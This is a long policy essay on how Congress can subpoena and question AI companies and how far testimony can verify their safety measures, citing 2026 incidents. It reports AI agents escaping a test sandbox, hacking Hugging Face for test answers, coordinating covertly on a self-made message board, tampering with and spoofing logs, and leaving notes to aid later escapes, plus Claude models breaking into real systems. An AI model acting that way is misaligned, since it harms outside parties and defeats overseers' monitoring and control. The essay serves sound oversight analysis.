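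That limit has proved weaker than it sounds. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a six-month prison sentence for a former college teacher who would not answer questions about the Communist Party. It held that Congress's need for the information outweighed his freedom of speech and association. *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) made subpoenas even harder to challenge. When an anti-war group sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting its bank records, the Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit. It added that a valid inquiry needs "no predictable end result", because investigations, like other research, sometimes produce nothing useful.

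After *Eastland*, an AI company that thinks a subpoena is unlawful usually cannot ask a judge to cancel it. It has to refuse and raise its objections when Congress or a prosecutor takes it to court. If the committee subpoenas the records from someone else, such as the cloud provider that hosts the company's models, the Court has suggested that the company could sue the provider to stop it from complying, as long as it does not sue the members themselves.

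*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) gives private companies little protection from congressional subpoenas. House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress needed the president's papers, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how good Congress's evidence of its purpose was, and how heavy the burden on the president would be. The Congressional Research Service reads these questions as tailored to presidential records and sees no sign that the Court meant to change the rules for anyone else. An AI company could perhaps invoke *Mazars* if a committee demanded records of the president's personal investment in it. Otherwise, the older cases, which are more favorable to Congress, still apply.

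### Why a hearing needs a possible law

Under the legislative-purpose requirement, a committee can force an AI company to testify only if Congress could legislate on what it learns. If the Constitution barred such legislation, the hearing could only expose the company, and under *Watkins* Congress may not compel testimony for that purpose alone. Hearings held as a substitute for legislation therefore still depend on Congress's power to legislate, at least when they rely on subpoenas.

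Legislation is "possible" here if Congress has the power to enact it, whether or not anyone intends to. A chair who opposes every AI bill can still issue a subpoena, since a committee may properly conclude from its inquiry that existing law is good enough. Courts do not examine members' motives, and even if congressional leaders promised never to regulate AI, their successors would still have the power to do so. The requirement is a bigger problem for a strict libertarian who believes that the Constitution gives Congress no authority over AI development. On that view, Congress cannot subpoena developers about it either and can only hold hearings at which they testify voluntarily.

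A committee also may not put a company on trial, because trials belong to the courts. This limit matters for requests like Greg Casar's, which asked whether negligence at the companies had led to the incidents. A committee may pursue that question to find out whether the law of negligence works for AI, even if the answers embarrass a particular company. In *McGrain*, a lower court blocked the Senate's inquiry because it considered the inquiry a trial of the attorney general, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. A company will seldom win by arguing that a committee is putting it on trial, although its chances would improve if the chair publicly said the purpose was punishment.

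### The penalties for lying and refusing

Four federal offences back up an investigation. All of them apply to executives personally.

| Offence | What it covers | Is an oath necessary? | Longest usual sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Deliberate lies in a committee's investigation, including to its staff | No | Five years |
| Perjury | Deliberate lies on a material point, with enough members present | Yes | Five years |
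| Obstruction | Corruptly hindering an inquiry, for instance by hiding or destroying documents | No | Five years |
| Contempt of Congress | Deliberately refusing a subpoena for testimony or documents | No | One year |

Most statements to committees are unsworn, so the false-statements law covers more of them than the perjury law does. An executive who lies in a voluntary interview with committee staff can go to prison. Swearing in the witness adds a possible perjury charge, but the maximum sentence is the same. The false-statements law is less certain to cover answers to individual members, because it applies to inquiries under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. A company that misled members who wrote to it on their own might not have broken that law.

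These laws also do not punish evasion. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. The questioner has to notice the evasion and ask again, which is harder when the subject is technical.

An executive who feared prosecution over an AI agent's hacking could also lawfully refuse to answer, because the Fifth Amendment protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. The committee could then vote, by a two-thirds majority, to seek a court order that forced the executive to testify and barred prosecutors from using the testimony or anything derived from it. Congress similarly compelled testimony from Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses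 at his trial. A hearing can therefore make it harder to enforce the existing laws that are supposed to make new rules unnecessary.

### What happens when a company refuses

Suppose an AI company receives a valid subpoena for its test results and sends nothing. Congress then has three ways to respond.

The usual response to a refusal is criminal contempt. The committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes, and its presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. The statute makes it the prosecutor's "duty" to put the case before a grand jury, but the Justice Department has long maintained that it may decline. The department also decides whether to prosecute the other three offences in the table, since a committee can only refer a suspected lie or a destroyed document to it. A contempt conviction punishes the witness but doesn't necessarily get the committee the documents.

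The election did not change who runs the Justice Department. In November, according to News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026), the department sent leading Democrats a letter that cited the phrase "legitimate legislative purpose" and raised the possibility of prosecution over aggressive oversight of Trump and his aides. That department may not be eager to prosecute an executive whose silence suits the White House. It might act more quickly against a company the president dislikes, so how useful the threat of prosecution is to Congress depends partly on which company it is investigating.

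The House or Senate can enforce a subpoena without the Justice Department by filing a civil suit. It asks a federal court to order the company to comply, and a company that defies the order is in contempt of court. A statute expressly allows the Senate to bring such suits against private parties. The House has no equivalent statute. Courts have let it sue before, but a company could contest its right to do so. In a dispute over testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, an appeals court panel ruled that the House lacked a legal basis for its suit. The parties settled while the full court was reconsidering that ruling, and the court then vacated it, which left the question open.

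Finally, either chamber can detain a witness on its own authority, as the Senate did with Daugherty, until he cooperates or the Congress ends. Neither has done so since the 1930s. Craig (2026), in *Congress Must Assert Enforceable Powers to Check a Rogue Executive*, argues that the new majorities can use this power against administration officials if the Justice Department will not act. Having the sergeant at arms arrest a technology executive would probably frighten other companies into cooperating, but it would also guarantee a court fight.

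All three routes are slow if the other side resists:

- Lloyd Barenblatt refused to answer in 1954, and the Supreme Court decided his case in 1959.
- The House subpoenaed McGahn in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021, behind closed doors.
- Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, defied a House subpoena in the autumn of 2021. A jury convicted him in July 2022 and he went to prison in July 2024, by which time the committee had been gone for 18 months. It never got his testimony.
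- The classified-advertising site Backpage, a private company, refused a Senate subpoena in October 2015. The Senate sued, and a judge ordered the company to comply in August 2016.

Backpage is the best comparison for an AI company, and its ten-month delay was the shortest of these. By the time a court ordered an AI company to hand over records about a model, the company might well have replaced that model. House subpoenas also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so one issued in the autumn of 2028 could expire before a judge rules.

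Subpoenas are still useful despite these delays, because most companies cooperate long before a court gets involved. They negotiate over what to send and when, and a public fight with Congress is damaging for a firm that wants government contracts or is about to sell shares. But a company with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to accept that damage, and the law allows it to delay for most of a year.

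### Trade secrets, lawyers and dangerous details

An AI company's most likely objection is that the committee wants trade secrets, such as its training methods. This is a weak legal reason to refuse. The federal Trade Secrets Act restricts what government employees may reveal, and the Congressional Research Service found no indication in the act's history that it was meant to apply to Congress. Courts have also held that private parties cannot withhold documents from Congress by citing a law against public disclosure, because giving a document to Congress does not count as publishing it.

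The company can still bargain, however. Committees often accept redactions or agree to read documents without taking copies. A company that has promised confidentiality to its customers may ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives it legal cover to hand over what it was willing to share anyway. The company's greater worry is that its information will become public after it complies. If a member reads a trade secret aloud at a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause prevents the company from suing. The committee's own rules offer some protection. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned a witness's contempt conviction for refusing to answer questions, because the committee had not followed its rule on when to question a witness in private. But overturning a conviction doesn't help a company whose secret is already public.

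Attorney–client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, is a better objection. It would usually succeed in court, but its force in Congress is uncertain. Congress has traditionally held that judges created the privilege for courtrooms and that a committee may accept or reject it after weighing its need for the information against the harm to the witness. In *Mazars*, however, the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep such privileges. The remark was not part of the ruling, and it is unclear how much weight a judge would give it. This could matter a good deal for AI, because if a company has outside lawyers investigate an incident, their report may be the fullest account of what went wrong, and the company can claim that it is privileged. The facts are not privileged, so the committee can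 still ask the engineers what they saw, but it will have to reconstruct the events itself with a smaller staff than the law firm had.

A third objection, which deserves more sympathy, is that a full account of how an AI agent escaped its testing environment might show other people how to repeat the attack, particularly if some of the weaknesses it used are still open. But no general rule lets a company withhold information from Congress because it is dangerous. Government classification seldom helps, since it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If the government has classified its own test results, members of Congress do not need security clearances to see them, but their aides do, and the executive branch claims the final say over which members need to know.

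Committees can hear dangerous information in a closed session. That is usually sensible, but the public learns nothing from it, as with the private meeting with company leaders in September. The most serious failures are the most likely to need a closed session, so companies will often face the least public pressure over them.

### A chief executive in another country

Congress can at least summon most of the people it wants to question, but in September 2026 Australia's Senate could not summon the heads of two AI companies. An OpenAI agent had got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens party then invited Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a hearing in Canberra on 1 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* that neither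 agreed to come. Both companies said the invitation had arrived too late, and Anthropic asked for another date.

Anthropic still planned to send other executives, and OpenAI arranged for its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to fly in and appear on 6 October before a different parliamentary committee in Sydney, one that had not asked for Altman. "This can't all be done behind closed doors," said Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs the Senate inquiry. The companies may really have declined because of the short notice, but they were free to choose which committee heard from them and who spoke. An Australian committee can summon people who are in Australia, but it cannot force someone to come from California.

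American committees have the same difficulty with foreign companies. They could not force the head of DeepSeek to come from China to testify, or the head of the French company Mistral to come from Paris. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works in London, though a committee could subpoena the parent company, Alphabet, in California. A binding rule can cover more companies, because a country can apply it to any company that sells a model to its residents, wherever the chief executive lives. Australia could make incident reports a condition of doing business there and get them without requiring executives to travel.

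## What testimony can show about safety measures

A chief executive can attend a hearing, answer every question honestly and still leave the committee unsure whether the company's safety measures work. A witness might supply four different things about a measure:

- a description of what the company does
- a commitment to keep doing it, or to do more
- evidence that staff followed the measure
- evidence that the measure works when staff follow it

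Hearings are good at producing descriptions of safety measures and commitments to them. An executive can give both from memory, members can follow them without technical training, and a promise made on camera is awkward to abandon. But evidence that staff followed a measure is in logs and internal messages, and evidence that it works comes from tests whose results specialists may dispute. An executive usually knows this evidence only from other people's summaries, and members typically have about five minutes each to ask about it.

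Staff can follow a measure that does nothing or neglect one that would have worked, and they can believe a measure is in place when it isn't. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters) relating to chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An executive who testified during those months that the filters were working could have been sincere but mistaken.

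### Checking one claim

If a chief executive tells a committee, "We stop testing when a model behaves dangerously," the statement describes a practice and may also be a commitment. The committee would need to ask more questions and read the documents behind the answers to find out whether the statement is true and whether the practice makes anyone safer.

| Question | Document to check | Could the company answer in public? |
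|---|---|---|
| What behaviour triggers a stop? | Written test procedure with its thresholds | In outline |
| Who can order a stop, including at night? | Written delegation of authority and the duty roster | Yes |
| Which tests does nobody monitor? | Records of monitoring coverage | The overall share, but not a list of gaps |
| How many tests did staff stop last year, and how long after the first warning sign? | Log of past stops, with times | Totals and delays |
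| How often did a model meet the trigger while testing went on? | Record of overrides, with names and reasons | The number, and some of the reasons |
| Who approved each restart, and what had changed? | Restart approvals | Usually |
| What dangerous behaviour did staff discover only afterwards? | Incident reports and later searches of transcripts | Yes, once the company has fixed the weaknesses |
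| Does the stop procedure catch dangerous behaviour planted as a drill? | Drill results | The results, but not the method |

Answers to the questions about triggers and authority complete the description of the procedure. Logs of stops, overrides and restarts are evidence that staff followed it, while late discoveries and drills are evidence of whether it works. A company could answer more of this in public than it might admit, because disclosing totals is less risky than disclosing details. However, the totals are of little use unless the committee can check them against the logs.

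An accurate count of stops can still mislead. A year without a stop might mean that the models behaved well or that the trigger was set too high to catch anything, and a log of stops lists only the dangers that somebody noticed. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even a perfectly kept log would have had no entry for the incident during that week.

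Finding what the log missed can take a lot of work. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found them in August while assembling material for the outside testers at METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

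Committee staff could not count on finding such incidents by reading a sample of transcripts. If each of the first three incidents had taken up a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. The fourth incident is a good argument for demanding documents as well as testimony. An executive who told Congress on 31 July that there had been three incidents would have been honest but wrong. The company discovered the fourth because it had to gather records for an outsider.

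The records themselves may be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July incident. A post on noze's company blog, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, says 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. A committee that obtained the logs would still need someone who could identify falsified records.

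### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has read both what Anthropic publishes about its safety measures and some of what it withholds, so its reviews offer a rough test of how far a public explanation can be trusted. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim of a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The three METR reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

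Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and only slightly to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers' finding on monitoring bears most directly on testimony. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a public appendix on how the company monitors its models' work inside the company and on the limitations of that monitoring. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and those examples led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An executive who read the public appendix aloud at a hearing could have described the system accurately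 and still left the committee with too favourable an impression. Outsiders can't tell how far off that impression would be without seeing the examples. The reviewers had read a fuller version of the company's own account but had not inspected the monitoring itself, so an inspection might have changed their view again.

The public report was fairly candid in places. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the public report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that meant only to reassure people would be unlikely to have volunteered that.

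METR soon had much better access. Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

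The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the fact of the redaction and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR said that much of it was open to several interpretations.

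A small difference in wording between the public and private versions of the August report was enough to change the impression it gave. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A chief executive could have repeated the public sentence under oath with little legal risk, and a member of Congress who had not seen the private estimate would have had little reason to ask whether "not yet" meant 1.2 or 1.97.

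METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In both the October and November reviews, Anthropic's main conclusion held, but some of the detail behind it looked worse. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, while finding several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a committee would not have when asking about an unreleased model.

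These comparisons come from a single company that allows outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a developer that shares nothing with evaluators could have a much wider gap between its public account and its records without anyone knowing.

METR is also not an auditor in the usual sense. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat its agreement with Anthropic as proof. Its criticisms are harder to dismiss, because friendship with the people under review is more likely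 to make an evaluator lenient than harsh.

### What OpenAI let METR examine

OpenAI set narrower terms when it asked METR to look into the July incident. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay them, according to noze. Their report stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

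OpenAI's main restriction on the investigators was to ask them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to both Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They still produced 91 pages on that week, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report. For its wider account, OpenAI engaged advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Outsiders therefore checked some of the rest, though OpenAI chose them.

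Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, objected to these terms when he testified to the Senate on 30 September. He said that several groups of agents had gone rogue, that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and that METR could investigate only one of the incidents (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). METR's investigation is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but poor evidence about how often such things happen at OpenAI, which a committee would need to know before accepting a claim that the company stops dangerous tests.

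### Who in Congress could check the answers

Congress has a power that METR lacks, since a company cannot revoke a subpoena, but few congressional staff are trained to interpret the logs that a subpoena might produce. The House and Senate also had several thousand fewer staff in 2023 than in the 1980s, according to the Brennan Center. Companies are ready to supply the missing expertise. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

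From 1974, the Office of Technology Assessment gave members of Congress independent analysis of new technology, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. The polygraph work is close to what AI hearings need because it examined whether a technique worked, not how its users described it. Congress closed the office in 1995, under Speaker Newt Gingrich, by cutting its funding. It never repealed the law that created the office, so a future Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

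Two other agencies do part of the job. The Congressional Research Service gives members legal and policy analysis but does not test models. The Government Accountability Office has a science and technology division that, as the Brennan Center notes, has written several reports on AI's uses and dangers. But the office's right to see records mainly covers federal agencies, so it could not demand the override log from a company.

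There are other proposals besides reviving the technology office. The Brennan Center proposed a technology committee with expert staff in each chamber, and a separate network of outside specialists run by the Government Accountability Office. Britain's Parliament already has a database of more than 15,000 organisations that its committees can use to find witnesses. Either chamber could create a new committee by its own resolution, without the president's signature, although existing committees would lose some of their jurisdiction and might resist. None of these proposals imposes a duty on any company, so someone who opposes new safety rules could support them all.

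With better advice, Congress would ask better questions. A specialist would know to ask about dangers that staff discovered late, while a generalist might ask only about the number of stops. Evaluating the answers would take more work, but it may be possible. Matching METR's team of six at each of five companies would take thirty people, far fewer than the thousands of posts Congress has lost. Pay would probably be a greater obstacle than numbers, since the Brennan Center attributes the shortage of expertise partly to salary caps, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

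As a shortcut, a committee could also subpoena METR for the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A private confidentiality agreement would probably not excuse METR from complying. But companies would then have less reason to give evaluators access, so the committee might get one good set of documents and no later ones.

### Leaving the checking to others

Defenders of hearings can answer that a committee only has to get a claim on the record, not verify it, because deliberately lying to Congress is a crime and whistleblowers, courts and investors can test the claim afterwards.

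An outside critic has already challenged one statement to Congress. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked this back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

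A claim can be tested later only if it is specific enough to be false. "We stopped 14 tests last year and overrode two of the stops" could be checked against a log, unlike "we take safety very seriously". Checking also requires that the records survive, but a company could probably delete its test logs routinely, before anyone asked for them, without breaking federal law. The criminal penalty applies only if the witness knew the statement was false, so it would not have applied to an executive who swore in July that Anthropic had found three incidents.

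Someone also has to see the contradiction and be free to report it. In September, a resignation letter from an Anthropic researcher named Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Years of hearings had not done that, which makes it harder to cite whistleblowers in defence of hearings. But Coxon worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, and a researcher on one team may not know what is in another team's records. Employees who do know may still need a whistleblower law before they can safely speak.

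Lawsuits can uncover more, because a judge can order a company to hand over its logs. But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and a dangerous test that staff stopped too late doesn't produce one if nobody was hurt. Investors can sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares, and Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing contains detailed claims they can hold the company to. They have less reason to care about an override that cost the company no money, even if it is the best available evidence that the stop procedure doesn't work.

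Sworn testimony is most useful for claims about the past, such as how many tests a company stopped, if the committee asks for the number and someone has recorded it. It is much less useful for a claim that a safeguard would contain a model more capable than any the company has built. No one has tested the safeguard on such a model, so whistleblowers and plaintiffs have no test records to produce, and evidence that the safeguard is inadequate may not appear until its failure causes harm.

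## What Congress has learned from AI companies since 2023

Congress has questioned AI companies at public hearings, in closed meetings and by letter since 2023. The table lists the main episodes, what the public learned from each, and what the companies did afterwards. Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law by early December 2026.

| Episode | Who spoke for the companies | Oath or subpoena | New to the public | What the companies changed |
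|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI and an IBM executive | Oath | Altman's case for regulation | Nothing evident |
| Closed Senate forums, autumn 2023 | Many of the industry's best-known chief executives | Neither | Written statements, and what guests told reporters | Nothing evident |
| Senate Commerce hearing, May 2025 | Altman and executives of Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave | No subpoena | Altman's change of position | Nothing evident |
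| Senate hearing on chatbots and minors, September 2025 | Nobody | No company witness | Parents' accounts, partly known from lawsuits | New protections for teenagers |
| Letters about the July incidents, August and September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, in writing | Neither | Perhaps some details of Anthropic's incidents | Tighter security, some of it already under way |
| Senate hearing on the incidents, 30 September 2026 | Nobody | No company witness | Mostly recommendations | Nothing evident |
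| Senate hearing on Nvidia, 3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang | Oath | An admission about smuggling | Too early to tell |

### Altman's first testimony and the closed forums

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He appeared voluntarily and under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as ranking member. The National's *US Senate holds hearing on regulating AI* (2023) reported that senators questioned him alongside other witnesses. Altman asked for regulation, including licences for the most powerful models.

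Most of what Sam Altman told senators about AI's dangers in May 2023 was familiar from his interviews. He was more definite about GPT-5, saying that OpenAI was not training it and had no plans to start in the next six months. He had already said in April that the company was not training it, so only the six-month timeframe was new. Two months after the hearing, OpenAI and six other companies made safety promises to the White House, which had negotiated them, rather than to Congress.

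Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried a different format that autumn. He and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". The first, on 13 September, brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang and dozens of senators. Nobody took an oath, reporters could not attend, and senators had to submit their questions in writing. Hawley stayed away because he objected to the largest companies advising Congress in private. Schumer told reporters afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, but the public learned little else about the discussion.

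The forums led to a 2024 report from Schumer's group, which recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it. Congress has done little to follow up on the report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

### Two hearings in 2025

By the time Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, he wanted much less from government. According to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said that requiring AI systems to be vetted before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he said he didn't think the industry needed it to, though it could help. The other witnesses, from Microsoft and the computing firms AMD and CoreWeave, also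 wanted light rules.

Legislators could now compare two statements by the same executive and ask what had changed, but they learned very little about whether any model was safe. The most concrete disclosure of the day was about another company's product. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said Microsoft did not let its employees use the app made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The hearing on chatbots and minors, which Hawley chaired on 16 September 2025, had more visible effects, although no AI company sent a witness. Parents described how their children had killed or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Some of the families had already sued, so the central facts were in court filings. One mother, who testified anonymously, added that the chatbot company Character.AI had tried to force her claim into private arbitration and had said its liability there was limited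 to $100.

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently from adults. Character.AI said the following month that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. The companies also faced other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies the week before the hearing, and California's legislature had just passed a chatbot bill. But the timing of OpenAI's announcement suggests that the hearing affected at least when the company acted.

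This is the best example from the AI record of public exposure changing what companies do, even though no executive revealed anything. The parents had seen the harm themselves, and viewers needed no technical knowledge to understand it. There are no comparable witnesses when an unreleased model escapes its test environment. The hearing also did not lead quickly to a statute. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors, and ABC News noted in September 2026 that a separate bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled.

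### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face and looked for the answers to the test. Drawing on the published investigations, Casar (2026) wrote in a follow-up letter to Altman that there were roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents coordinated on a message board they had made, and none alerted a human.

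OpenAI had earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the company's own timeline. The first entry on the message board appeared on 12 May. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents soon had a message board again. They used credentials for Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

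OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own test records, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed the first three Claude incidents.

Members of Congress proposed legislation before questioning anyone in public. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported two bills on 23 July, two days after the announcement. One would let federal authorities halt an AI model. The other, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A bill that detailed was probably well advanced before the incident, which is some evidence that earlier work in Congress had not been wasted.

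The first inquiries were private. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, at the end of July (Stanciuc, 2026). On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter set no deadline and included no list of questions (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

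### The letters of 10 August and the replies

On 10 August, Greg Casar and other House Democrats wrote to Speaker Johnson to request public hearings (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 signed the one to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026).

The 23 questions to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) also published, were good ones. Members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework (its safety framework), on what date and by whose decision. They asked how many times in the past year a model working inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also asked whether models had left notes to help later models escape control, as Reuters had reported, and asked OpenAI to release its logs.

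Anthropic replied by the deadline of 24 August and OpenAI replied on 31 August. Neither released any logs. OpenAI mostly referred Casar to material already public: its report of 26 August, a conference presentation, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports by Hugging Face and the software firm JFrog. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged earlier "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but didn't describe or count them. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar called the response insufficient and listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including how many unauthorised actions there had been, how the models were classified, what had happened to stolen data and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident.

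Anthropic's reply was more informative, judging by the passages Casar (2026) cited in his answer to Dario Amodei. The company's earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. In one case, a model, Mythos 5, recognised that its next step would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic's public post of 30 July may have already covered some of this. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had exceeded their limits over the past year.

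Anthropic also told Casar that its safeguards for released models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". It is useful to have such a specific claim in writing, but Casar pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could test it without the logs, which he could not subpoena as a minority member. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

It is hard to attribute the companies' security changes to the letters. Altman said in a podcast published on 28 July, almost two weeks before the letters went out, that OpenAI had "paused training". By early September the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its frontier models until it finished security work, and promised to monitor models' written reasoning more widely. Anthropic committed to a METR review. These later steps came after the letters, so congressional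 attention may have contributed, but the companies had other reasons to act. Hugging Face was a victim with a grievance, customers were worried, and the story was widely reported.

### Hawley's inquiry and the September hearing

Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the first hearing in 2023, both wrote to Altman in early September 2026. Blumenthal (2026) sent seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and an explanation of how the company missed nearly 20,000 messages that agents had posted on public websites. He also asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra weeks after discovering the break-in. The company had described that model as harder to monitor.

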